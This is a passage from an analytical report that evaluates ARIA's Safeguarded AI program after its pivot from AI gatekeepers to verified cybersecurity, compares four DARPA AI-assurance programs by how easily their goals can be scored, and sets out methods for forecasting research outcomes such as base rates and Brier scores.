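In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA canceled the award. Dalrymple described the decision in an interview with ARIA. He had told colleagues that he would more likely than not reject every applicant, because he now expected commercial AI to supply many of the same capabilities. He based this on the previous year's leading models, which had all been more capable than he expected, and on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just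 stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized that this was possible. Ilan Gur, then chief executive, agreed at once, and the £18m went to the tools instead.

#### The physical applications

In 2026 ARIA also dropped the second phase of its application projects, which would have tried safeguarded AI in physical settings. ARIA gave a different reason for this decision. It had wanted to show companies how to offer AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chatbot. The plan depended on the possibility that developers of dangerous models would hold them back from open release. ARIA concluded that AI progress had ruled this out, and that cybersecurity was now the more urgent problem.

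#### New directors and a new thesis

Dalrymple became a technical advisor between the interview and May 2026. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the program since before it began, took over as director. ARIA still listed her in that role in mid-October. By December 2, the team list on ARIA's program page no longer included her or named another director, and ARIA gave no reason there. The list may just be partly updated. Whether the program has a director matters to an evaluator because an ARPA-style agency relies on one person to answer for a program's goals.

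In May 2026 Ammann published a new thesis for the program. She defined success "in the narrow sense" as producing "credible proof points" before the program ends, meaning applications that show AI-assisted formal methods working on important systems, plus a toolkit that makes them possible. She also wrote that international agreement on gatekeepers, the verified safeguards through which AI would have to act, had become less likely in time, so the program would concentrate on making society harder to attack.

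The program's purpose has shifted from mainly making AI safe to mainly using AI to make other things safe. In April 2025, ARIA was still promising a gatekeeper that would reduce the risks of other AI agents, with guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. It now wants fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical systems.

ARIA also changed its labels, which can confuse anyone comparing the documents. "Technical Area 2" meant machine learning until the pivot and has meant applications since May 2026.

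### Three claimed paths to impact

Ammann's thesis describes three ways in which the program might matter:

- **Direct impact** comes from verified systems that real users can compare with what they have now.
- **Ecosystem impact** comes from researchers and companies who build on the free toolkit after the program ends.
- **Discursive impact** comes from deployed systems that change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is achievable.

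By the end of 2027 an evaluator will be able to judge direct impact and perhaps the beginnings of the other kinds. Ammann expects the most important applications to come later, from people ARIA never funded. She compares the toolkit, at its most ambitious, with the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd proposed in 1970 and an industry later built on. That is a reasonable hope for a shared tool, and it explains why tooling got the £18m. But it also means that most of the claimed benefit would come after the program has been formally judged.

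Ammann's thesis states that nobody has yet worked out how to look after the toolkit once ARIA's funding ends. Someone will have to maintain the code, write documentation and agree on standards. If ARIA names an organization to do this work, and its budget, before the program closes, ecosystem impact will be much more credible.

The goal of discursive impact no longer has a numerical target. In his model, Dalrymple at least specified how far opinion would have to move, and in what units. Under Ammann's version, almost any change in expert opinion would count as progress.

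### What the program has produced

#### Theory and tools

ARIA has funded 22 theory projects, most of them at universities. It wants them to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems will write world models, specifications and proof certificates. In May 2026 Ammann still described it as something the program aimed to deliver. By September, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, at least seven of the 22 had closed, though a project can close just because its grant has run out.

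Among the papers published so far is one from April 2026 by Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project. It is about combining Lyapunov functions, which are used to prove that a system is stable. This is relevant to the power grid because a proof for a thousand substations may be feasible only if engineers can assemble it from proofs about smaller parts. Such a theorem is a step toward the original goal but a long way from a working controller.

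The toolkit has two main parts. One is a database for AI agents that stores programs, specifications and proofs, and will record a theorem only if a valid proof comes with it. Many agents could work on copies at once and merge their results. The other is an interface to help people find hidden assumptions and odd cases in a specification. As proofs become easier to produce, checking specifications becomes a larger share of the remaining work, so the interface may turn out to be the more valuable part. In December 2026 ARIA was still building and testing the toolkit.

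#### Nine application teams

Under Dalrymple's plan, the nine teams in the first phase of applications would work part-time, finding out what users needed and drafting models by hand until the program's tools were ready. The plan did not call for them to deploy anything. ARIA let them finish and considered extensions for a few that had done exceptionally well, but it canceled the phase they were preparing for.

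Two of the nine were led from Oxford. According to the University of Oxford (2025), one aimed to provide formal guarantees for AI that automates business processes. The researchers planned to use PRISM, an existing tool for verifying systems that involve chance, and to apply the method with industrial partners.

ARIA has publicized SAILS more than any other team. SAILS works on pharmaceutical supply chains, and its leaders are Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan, who run the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models and picked out the most promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

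This work is useful preparation, and the interviews give some evidence about whether anyone would buy such a system. But the interviews and models don't refute any of the three skeptical claims. ARIA chose SAILS as its showcase, so the other eight teams have probably made less progress, or progress that is harder to describe.

#### Eight cybersecurity projects

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20m for cybersecurity, enough for three to six teams of builders and a red team. It eventually funded eight projects with £22m, an average of about £2.75m each. The projects range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices.

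Ammann made the case for this work in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI that finds flaws helps attackers and defenders about equally, but defenders must also get every repair installed, often on old systems that can't be switched off, and attackers can strike in the meantime. Each repair fixes only one flaw, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of them. She conceded that writing correct specifications for real systems remains hard.

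More projects may follow. ARIA accepted a second round of applications until October 31 and was due to tell applicants the outcome by November 30, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Two days after that second date, the program page still listed eight projects.

### Eight weeks to build, attack and choose again

The cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles. One of ARIA's example targets is a program that decides which devices may join a WireGuard network and which other devices each one can reach. WireGuard is software that links computers into a private, encrypted network.

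- **Weeks 1 to 6.** The builders write the program and prove that only approved devices can find or reach anything, even after the rules change or a device loses its approval. The red team watches throughout.
- **Week 7.** The red team attacks. It might try to enroll a fake device, or take over a real one and keep using its old settings after the network has expelled it. If an attack works, the red team records it so that others can repeat it.
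- **Week 8.** The builders study the report and agree on the next target with ARIA.

A successful attack could exploit a gap in the specification or a flaw in WireGuard itself, which the proof assumes is secure, so each attack report should name the assumption that failed. Ten break-ins through unverified hardware would suggest a very different problem from ten caused by bad specifications.

If the projects started on September 1, as planned, the red team made its first attacks in mid-October and the first cycle ended in late October. ARIA's program page had no results on December 2, and ARIA seems to have published none elsewhere. That is hardly evidence either way, because a program that was doing well could easily have published nothing six weeks after its first tests. ARIA has planned an interim milestone and workshop after three cycles, which should fall in the second half of February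 2027, so a lack of published results in the spring would be more worrying.

The larger number of projects may strain the testing, because ARIA planned to test at most five systems at a time. If all eight projects are building software, the red team could have to attack eight systems in the same week, unless ARIA has enlarged the contract or staggered the schedules. Each result should therefore list the hours spent attacking that system.

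### The scorecard in December 2026

| Goal in the 2024 plan | Status | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that lets experts who aren't mathematicians model their systems and specify safety | Open | ARIA widened the tool's scope and gave it another £18m, but has not finished it |
| An AI controller with proven safety limits that beats its rivals in simulation | Abandoned | ARIA canceled the award in November 2025; some theory work on certifying such controllers continues |
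| An organization that runs a safeguarded AI system in production | Replaced | ARIA now wants organizations to adopt verified security software |
| A demonstration that beats existing operations in a field such as power grids | Replaced | Demonstrations in cybersecurity come first |
| Scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is a viable path | Open | Ammann kept a looser aim of changing what experts think is achievable |
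| Agreement to use powerful AI only behind verified safeguards | Abandoned | Ammann judged that it was unlikely to come in time |

Some of these labels are debatable. "Replaced" seems fairer than "open" for the demonstration goal because ARIA has no second phase of physical projects to carry it out. A supporter could still call the goal open, since ARIA mentions grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trials as places where it might demonstrate its methods. Ammann has also left open the possibility of another call for applications in 2027. The cybersecurity call took about three and a half months from its announcement to the planned start of work. At the same pace, a call in January 2027 would leave a grid project about eight months, which is very little time to persuade a grid operator to take part. A demonstration is more likely to come from an extension for a team such as SAILS.

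Dalrymple asked for a field worth billions of pounds in total, and Ammann asks for applications worth hundreds of millions a year, which comes to much the same over the long run. But the new definition of success no longer specifies a field, a rival to beat or the margin to beat it by.

### Good management when the facts changed

Changing a plan is normal in this kind of research, so Safeguarded AI's change of course is weak evidence about the program's quality. The reasons for the change and its timing are more informative.

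ARIA's handling of the machine-learning award looks good. ARIA stopped the award before the work began, so the decision can't have been a way to hide a missed milestone. It also publicly explained the decision with a prediction that others could check, that commercial AI would improve quickly, and it did. Less than a year later, Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). A small nonprofit would have struggled to stay ahead of that progress.

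But the prediction has come true mainly for software. The canceled team was also supposed to help experts model physical systems and to train controllers that could be verified against those models. Progress on software proofs is much weaker evidence that these abilities will arrive on their own. Dalrymple claimed only that many of the capabilities would come by default, and ARIA has not said who will supply the others.

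ARIA has also been fairly candid about what changed. The original thesis is still online, and Ammann's version opens with an account of the changes. She also describes the original aim in stronger terms than Dalrymple did, whereas people who want to disguise a retreat usually play down where they started. Dalrymple wrote of a consensus that a safe route was feasible, which he hoped would lead to agreement to follow it, while Ammann describes the original aim as a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

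### Moved goalposts

The decision to drop physical applications is harder to defend on the published record. If dangerous AI is freely available, a gatekeeper on one company's system will do less to reduce the overall risk, which is a good reason to expect less from gatekeepers as a safety policy. But a verified grid controller would be just as useful to a grid operator, and the claim that nobody would use one remains untested.

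In its explanation, ARIA also didn't say what the nine application teams, which were still working when it made the decision, had found. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the teams had found that customers weren't interested, which would be one of the program's most important results so far, or that customers were eager, which would mean ARIA gave up something valuable.

The new direction is also easier. Unlike the original plan, it has a successful precedent, HACMS, and it mostly avoids the need for a trustworthy model of a messy environment.

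Dalrymple reasonably answered that he expected AI to change society sooner than he had previously thought, and that software gives results faster than power stations do. ARIA's incoming chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had run HACMS. Her experience may have made the field more attractive to ARIA, or simply made ARIA better at judging the field.

Ammann wants to keep "recalibrating what counts as the new ambitious frontier" as AI improves. This is sensible, since a target that was hard in September 2026 may be trivial a year later. But it would also let a team whose system had just failed to withstand an attack switch to an easier target and describe the change as recalibration.

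### How to score a pivot

Both readings can be right at once. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how.

| Plan | Chance of success | Value of success | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan, as it looked in 2024 | 10% | £2bn | £200m |
| Original plan, after AI progress | 10% | £1bn | £100m |
| New plan | 50% | £300m | £150m |

In this example, AI companies were going to supply half of the original benefit anyway, so continuing would have been worth only £100m, and switching was the right decision. But the new plan is worth less than ARIA first promised, and it is five times as likely to end in something ARIA can call a success. A reader who saw only the final announcement would misjudge how well the program had done.

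An evaluator should therefore mark a pivot separately on three things: results against the original goals, including those the program dropped; results against the new goals, with a note of how much easier they are; and the decision to change goals, given what the people making it knew at the time. On the evidence so far, ARIA would get a high mark for deciding to cancel the machine-learning award and an uncertain one for deciding to drop the physical applications. It is too early to mark results against the new goals.

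Better records would make the uncertain mark easier to settle:

| Record | If the pivot was good management | If ARIA moved the goalposts |
|---|---|---|
| Internal notes from before November 2025 | They say what level of AI progress would make the award unnecessary | The reason appears only once the decision is near |
| Final reports of the nine application teams | ARIA weighed their findings and can show why cybersecurity was better | Disappointing findings went unmentioned |
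| Outside experts' estimates of the old and new goals, made without knowing the results | The new goals are still difficult | Most experts thought the new goals were nearly certain |
| A dated list of every cybersecurity target | Targets get harder, and failures stay on the list | Targets get easier after a successful attack, or disappear |
| Pass marks for 2027 | ARIA publishes them before it knows the results | ARIA decides afterward what counted |

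Most of these records probably exist already in some form. ARIA approves every target, receives every red-team report and requires regular progress reports from its teams, so publishing a list would take very little work. It would have to withhold some details of successful attacks until the builders had fixed the flaws.

The pass marks are the most urgent, because they lose their value once the results are known. Before the February workshop, for example, ARIA could state how many of the eight projects should have a component that survives a full week of attack, and how many should have one in daily use at an organization that ARIA doesn't fund. It could also say what would persuade it to return to power grids. If it sets the numbers too low, outsiders can point that out while there is still time to raise them.

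## What can be said about other government programs?

Four DARPA programs share Safeguarded AI's general aim. None was due to finish before the end of 2026, so it is too early to say whether they have worked, but some will be easier to judge than others because their published goals are more precise. The most precise goal is to predict an AI model's test results to within 5%, and the vaguest is to build autonomous machines that deserve people's trust.

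- **Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)** looks for mathematics that can guarantee what a generative AI model will and won't be able to do.
- **Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)** combines neural networks with explicit rules, so that engineers can check more of what an autonomous machine will do.
- **Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)** aims to build large AI systems out of smaller ones, with a proof for every answer.
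- **Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)** develops tools that let ordinary programmers prove things about their software.

PROVERS is a borderline case because it covers all kinds of software and uses AI mainly to help write and repair proofs. It is still worth including because Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity teams now do similar work. All four programs belong to DARPA, so they are a poor guide to the progress of other funders' programs, such as the US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and ARIA's own Scaling Trust.

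### Money, dates and targets

The best budget figures are for ANSR. They total about $47m for fiscal years 2023 to 2026, according to Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), which takes them from the Pentagon's budget documents. For two of the other programs, the available figures are for single contracts. The software company that tests AIQ's results has a $3.7m contract, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), and BAE Systems has a $6m contract under PROVERS, according to Joint Forces News' *DARPA Awards FAST Labs $6m PROVERS Contract* (2024). CLARA pays at most $2m per award, according to SamSearch's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026).

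| Program | Known funding | Planned dates | Promised result | Main measures | Ease of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIQ | $3.7m for the tester | Three years from January 2025 | Guarantees of what generative AI can and can't do | Predictions within 5% of test results | Easy |
| ANSR | About $47m | Four years from January 2023 | A drone that scouts a city safely without human help | Less than 5% loss of performance when conditions change; tenfold improvement on existing systems | Hard |
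| CLARA | Up to $2m per award | Two years; proposals closed in April 2026 | Large AI systems that prove each answer | Full verifiability with no more errors than the best existing system | Mixed |
| PROVERS | $6m for BAE Systems | Three and a half years; proposals closed in June 2023 | Proof tools for programmers without special training | Kinds of property proved; share of proof lines repaired by hand; serious flaws a red team still finds | Easy for one team, hard across teams |

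### Predicting a test score

DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), the document that invited proposals for AIQ, divides the work between theorists and testers and bars any organization from doing both. The theorists see how an AI model performed on some problems and predict how it will perform on others. The testers then run the model and compare its performance with the predictions. Each prediction should be within 5% of the measured value.

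Suppose the measured value is the share of hidden questions a model answers correctly, and that share is 80%. A prediction of 77% passes, while one of 70% fails. Judging the result doesn't require interviewing an expert or deciding what the program was for.

An evaluator still has to settle some details before the test:

- **What 5% means.** If a model scores 20% on a hard test, five percentage points either way allows any prediction from 15% to 25%. Five percent of the score allows only 19% to 21%.
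- **How many questions the test has.** Suppose a model's true success rate is 80% and the theorists predict exactly that. On a test of 100 questions, bad luck would still put the score more than five points away about one time in six. On 1,000 questions, this would almost never happen.
- **What the prediction has to beat.** The simplest method is to assume that a model will do as well on the hidden questions as on the visible ones. If there are thousands of questions and the hidden ones are a random sample, this will nearly always come within five points, with no new mathematics at all.

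Passing on a different kind of question would be much stronger evidence for AIQ's theories than passing on a random sample, which would be weak evidence. DARPA's plan does get harder in this way, because the theorists have to move from individual problems to whole classes of problems, and then to predicting which of several models will do best at a class, such as whether Meta's Llama or Microsoft's Phi-2 is better at logical reasoning. Kitware also plans to generate difficult problems unlike those in existing tests. The most informative result would be the theory's margin over the simple guess on those problems.

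Even a perfect score would fall short of DARPA's stated goal. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified*, the program's web page, describes that goal as guaranteed performance, but a hundred accurate predictions don't guarantee that the next one will be accurate. A guarantee would require a theorem stating the conditions under which the prediction must hold, and evidence that real use meets those conditions. A predictable model can also be unsafe. A team that correctly predicted that a chatbot would give dangerous advice in 12% of cases would meet the target. The prediction would help people decide whether to release the chatbot, but it wouldn't make the chatbot safer.

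AIQ's first major evaluation should be close. DARPA planned to evaluate every team at the end of the program's first phase, which lasts 18 months. It told applicants to budget for a start in January 2025, but SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) dates the contract of one team, at the research institute SRI International, to May 15 of that year. If the first phase began then, it would end in November 2026.

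The program's public output so far consists of research papers and tools. Kitware has presented a workshop paper on "evaluation cards", which record what a developer claims about an AI system and how a tester should check it. AIQ also helped fund *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), a paper on forecasting test results. According to its summary, *Combining theory and benchmarks*, a 2026 conference talk by AIQ's manager, Shafto, reviews the program's first year and points out "promising avenues". That is a modest claim for a first year, and an evaluator cannot score it.

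### Defining trust

DARPA started ANSR to address a weakness in its earlier work on assurance for machines with learned components. According to DARPA's call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), earlier researchers had built monitors that detected when a learned component was in a situation it couldn't handle and handed control to a backup. This kept the machine safe, but if the backup took over too often, the machine couldn't finish its mission. Engineers could retrain the faulty component, but had no guarantee that this would remove the fault.

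DARPA proposed to fix this by changing how the component learns. In one version, a neural network learns from data as usual, while a second process searches for a combination of known rules, such as equations of motion or short programs, that reproduces the same data. The system alternates between the two processes until the rules stop changing, then uses both the network and the rules to make decisions. Engineers can check the rules against a specification, which they can't easily do with the network.

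The program is supposed to end with a live exercise in which a drone scouts a crowded city. A person chooses the area, and the drone decides where to fly and works out who is friendly, hostile or neutral.

DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it copes with changed conditions and hostile interference, if evidence supports the claims about its safety, and if its behavior is predictable relative to a specification. The definition is sensible, but each part needs a threshold. DARPA admitted that "Trustworthiness is challenging to quantify" and made measuring it a research task for the testers, the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. It is better to give this task to the testers than to the builders, but if the measure is still being developed while the builders work, nobody can set a complete pass mark in advance.

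ANSR does have two numerical targets, but both need careful interpretation. One is that performance should drop by less than 5% when testers alter a scene, for instance by changing how people and vehicles move. A bad system can easily meet this target while a much better one fails it. A system whose accuracy falls from 40% to 39% has lost 2.5% of its performance and passes, while one that falls from 95% to 90% has lost 5.3% and fails. The target is therefore informative only if systems must also reach a minimum level of performance.

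The other target, a tenfold improvement on existing systems, doesn't supply that minimum either, because existing systems keep improving. DARPA projected that existing AI would recognize objects with about 60% accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a tenfold improvement on this measure would have to mean a tenth of the errors, or 96% accuracy. That would be a demanding standard in 2022, but it gets easier to meet every year that ordinary AI improves. DARPA's figure for recognizing activities, 30% to 40% at best, came from tests in 2020. A drone that beat those figures in 2027 might owe its success to better commercial models and not to ANSR's rules. A fair test would compare it with a drone flying the same mission with the best ordinary AI available that month.

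A better measure may be what DARPA calls the "assured region", the set of situations in which a team can show that the system meets its specification. Teams have to estimate the risk in all other situations. A commander could learn a great deal from the share of a real mission that falls inside the region. But teams may relax the specification to enlarge the region, so the share means little unless they publish the specification with it.

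The live exercise will be easy to overrate. If the drone flew 20 missions without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Its makers would need about 300 missions without a crash to lower that limit to 1%.

AIQ is easier to score than ANSR, mainly because its target is a number that a separate organization can measure many times at little cost. ANSR's target depends on judgments about what counts as a realistic change, a fair rival and an acceptable risk, and each live test is expensive. But ANSR's goal is closer to what drone users need to know. An agency that chose programs only because they were easy to score would avoid questions like ANSR's.

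### A proof for every answer

CLARA's targets are more complete than ANSR's. Grosof (2026) set them out for applicants in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* two months before the deadline. A system must be "fully verifiable" and make no more errors than the best existing system, so a team can't pass with a system that is verifiable but inaccurate. The system must also combine at least two kinds of AI in the first phase and at least three in the second, and make more reliable decisions than systems built in the usual way.

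In CLARA, "verifiable" means that software can automatically prove each answer from the system's rules and what it has learned. Such a proof doesn't establish that the rules themselves are correct. If a supply-planning system's rules give a port twice its real capacity, the system can produce a valid proof of an impossible delivery date. People also get an explanation they can follow line by line, which should help them find the mistake.

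One of Grosof's examples shows how an assumption about the world can enter unnoticed. Suppose a system reasons about 600 statements, each either true or false. To describe how likely every combination is, it would need 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than 10¹⁸⁰ and far beyond any computer. If the statements fall into 60 groups of ten, and the groups don't affect one another, the system needs only

60 × 2¹⁰ = 61,440 numbers.

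This makes the calculation easy, but only by assuming the groups are independent. If a storm closes a port and grounds the aircraft that would have replaced its ships, a planner that treats ports and aircraft as independent will underestimate the risk.

CLARA also requires computing time to grow polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A mathematician can check this exactly, but meeting the requirement doesn't ensure that a system is fast enough to use. If time grew with the tenth power, a problem with 1,000 parts could take 10³⁰ steps. A time limit on a problem of realistic size would be a more useful requirement.

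### Proofs that survive an update

A proof about software can stop working whenever someone changes the code, and repairing it normally takes an expert. PROVERS measures how much of that repair still needs human work. DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) cites an encouraging precedent from Amazon, whose tools automatically corrected the proofs for its encryption software after 953 of 956 changes over a year. PROVERS counts lines of proof rather than changes, so its results won't be directly comparable, since three difficult changes could account for most of the manual work.

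The program also tests whether non-experts can use its tools. The need for experts was a major obstacle to adoption after HACMS. Experts in formal methods may help without limit in the first phase, but by the third, developers with ordinary degrees and no training in formal methods are supposed to run the demonstration themselves. This is one of the best milestones in any of the four programs because a tool that only its inventors can use will fail it. An evaluator should check how the teams choose those developers and how much coaching they get.

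A red team attacks each system, usually for two to four weeks, before the work starts and again at the end of each phase. HACMS also tested its vehicles before and after the work, which was one of its strengths.

The results will be hard to compare across teams because each team proposes the properties it will prove. The team that supplies the software also writes the changes that test the repair tools, and DARPA told applicants that these changes "are not meant to be 'surprises'". Cooperation makes sense early in a tool's development, but a team that knows what changes to expect can prepare for them. A test late in the program with changes written by outsiders would be much more convincing, especially if a commercial AI model attempted the same repairs for comparison.

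### What outsiders can see

DARPA's web pages for AIQ and PROVERS describe the programs' goals but list no budgets or scores. DARPA's *PROVERS* gives the program's length as 42 months and mentions a separate research center that evaluates the results and collects the evidence. That evidence is the best place to start when judging the program. HigherGov's *Pipelined Reasoning Of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems (PROVERS)* lists phases of 12, 18 and 12 months, each with its own targets.

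For ANSR, the documents to look for are the final reports that every team must send DARPA after each phase. They should record the targets at the time, which matters because the testers were allowed to refine them. Without these reports, the program's later history is hard to interpret. Its budget fell from $19m in fiscal 2025 to $4m in 2026, which Forecast International attributes to a reorganization and, probably, to the program nearing its end. Its manager, Alvaro Velasquez, left in August 2025 to run a company, according to his profile at the University of Colorado Boulder. Neither the smaller budget nor his departure is a sign of failure, and three years is a normal term at DARPA. But his successor inherited the most important test, the live demonstration phase, which was originally scheduled to start two months after he left.

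CLARA has had little time to produce results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program* describes a two-phase plan with payments tied to milestones. A public list of the milestones DARPA did and did not pay for would be a useful record of progress.

### Fewer than four independent cases

Several organizations work on more than one of the programs. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) lists SRI, Carnegie Mellon University and Collins Aerospace among those working on ANSR. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* gives SRI's share of ANSR as $5.4m. SRI also works on AIQ, and Carnegie Mellon and Collins also work on PROVERS. Because these organizations are large, different people may work on each program, but they may still share tools and habits of thought.

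PROVERS is also closely related to HACMS. Trustworthy Systems' *Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* describes a PROVERS project that builds on SMACCM, the part of HACMS that rebuilt the drone and the helicopter. If that project does well, it will show that experienced people can extend a method that already worked, but it will be weaker evidence that a new team could do the same.

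ANSR and CLARA also share a basic assumption, that combining neural networks with explicit rules will produce better assurance than neural networks alone. ANSR's planners also expected the trend toward ever-larger neural networks to be unsustainable, but companies have kept building them. If large models keep improving faster than hybrids, that could keep both programs from outperforming their rivals.

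A standard formula shows how much this reduces the evidence. If *n* programs have outcomes with an average correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information about the typical success rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent programs. With four programs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. The 0.5 is a guess, and the true figure could be much lower, since AIQ's mathematics has little to do with repairing proofs. The tests also seem largely separate, with Johns Hopkins grading ANSR and Kitware grading AIQ. But even if all four programs succeeded, an evaluator should count them as perhaps two or three successes.

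## How can the outcome of such a program be forecast?

An evaluator can forecast a research program's outcome by breaking "Will it succeed?" into a few questions, each with a date and a test, estimating the answers from past cases, and recording the estimates so that others can score them later. By this method, as of December 2026, Safeguarded AI will probably produce a verified component that survives an independent attack by the end of 2027, and has slightly less than an even chance of having one used outside the program by the end of 2028. AI controllers with proven safety limits will probably not be running critical infrastructure by 2030. These estimates are judgments, so the reasoning behind them matters more than the numbers.

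### A procedure

1. Write a question with a date and a test. Nobody can score "Will the program succeed?", but anyone can score "Will an organization that ARIA doesn't fund be running one of the program's components on December 31, 2028?" Name a judge other than the forecaster.
2. Choose two or three reference classes. No single class will match the new case closely, and the spread between their base rates shows how uncertain the starting point is.
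3. Set a starting range that covers most of that spread, then adjust it for known differences.
4. When a milestone arrives, multiply the odds by its likelihood ratio.
5. Record the estimate, the date and the reasons, and keep the old entry when the estimate changes.

Writing a good forecasting question is hard. Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events, hosted the question *Will a gatekeeper be deployed in the real world by EoY 2025?*, which was about the verified safeguards that ARIA originally planned. When a reader asked whether very simple AI would count, even "a thermostat", the question's author replied that it didn't matter how advanced the AI was. A yes might therefore have been almost no evidence that the idea works for dangerous AI.

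### Estimating from a few cases

If *k* of *n* past cases succeeded, the obvious estimate for the next one is *k*/*n*. This is too extreme when there are few cases. HACMS is one success in one case, but that doesn't make the next such program certain to succeed. A standard correction is

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The formula is exact if the forecaster considered every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely before seeing any cases, an assumption statisticians call a uniform prior. This prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed cases.

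| Past cases | Simple share | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Undefined | 50% |
| 1 success in 1 | 100% | 67% |
| 0 successes in 3 | 0% | 20% |
| 12 successes in 18, as in DARPA's 1991 programs | 67% | 65% |

A uniform prior starts at a 50% chance of success, which is too high for ambitious research. A forecaster who thinks that about one in ten such goals succeeds could add one imaginary success and nine imaginary failures, which gives an estimate of (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 10) after *k* successes in *n* cases. After one success in one case, the estimate is 18%, compared with 67% under the uniform prior, so with this little data the estimate depends more on the prior than on the observed cases.

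Neither formula corrects for a biased list of cases. HACMS, seL4 and CompCert all succeeded, which gives an estimate of 80%, but people remember them because they worked. Adding two forgotten failures to the list would lower the estimate to 57%.

### Chains of steps

Most outcomes require several things to go right. The chance that all of them do is the product of conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

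The product falls quickly as the chain gets longer:

| Chance of each step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 50% | 13% | 3% | 0.1% |

A common mistake is to multiply the overall probabilities of successive steps instead of using the probability of each step given that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose a component has an 80% chance of surviving an attack and a 40% chance of being adopted, and nobody would adopt a component that had failed. Every adopted component must then have survived, so the chance of both is 40%, not the 32% obtained by multiplying the two figures. The correct figure for the second step is 50%, the chance of adoption given survival.

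A long chain of steps can also make almost any plan look impossible. A forecaster who splits a plan into ten steps will rarely give any step a 100% chance of success, and may forget that a failed step can have a substitute. For instance, if a regulator won't accept a proof as evidence, an operator may still be able to use the controller to advise its staff.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade probability forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

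Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the forecast probability of event *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

The score rewards both calibration and resolution. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half of all projects fail, someone who gives every project a 50% chance of success is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

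A good score can also come from easy questions. If only 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who gives each one a 5% chance scores about 0.05. Forecasters should try to beat the score they would get by giving the base rate for every question.

### How well do people forecast research?

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, asks its staff for predictions when they recommend a grant. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 743 had come due and been scored as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. About half of the predictions came true, and predicting 50% every time would have scored a worse 0.25.

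The staff were well calibrated overall but had low resolution. Prieto reports a suggestion from a colleague, Luke Muehlhauser, that resolution may have been low because staff spent only seconds or minutes on most predictions. The staff were overconfident when nearly certain. Only five of the eight predictions they made with more than 90% confidence came true. Under a uniform prior, the true rate for such predictions is probably between 35% and 83%. Five of the 44 events they rated least likely also happened, about twice as many as their estimates implied, although that could be chance.

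This record is only a rough guide to how well people can forecast research, because the predictions also covered matters such as hiring and whether a grant would be renewed. The staff usually scored their own predictions, and another 487 were overdue for scoring. GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, had a similar backlog when it reviewed the 660 grant forecasts it made between 2021 and 2023, as only 198 had results. The forecasts that resolve first may not be typical of the rest.

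Longer-range forecasts are harder to learn from. Prieto found that they were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, possibly because staff avoided the hardest long-range questions. Few of the predictions were for more than four years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but many old forecasts were too vague to judge.

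#### Panels of experts

For the National Research Council's *Prospective Evaluation of Applied Energy Research and Development at DOE (Phase Two)* (2007), six panels of experts estimated what US energy research programs would achieve. Each panel drew a decision tree, which is a branching set of conditional probabilities, and considered outcomes with and without government funding. The difference between the two was the program's expected contribution.

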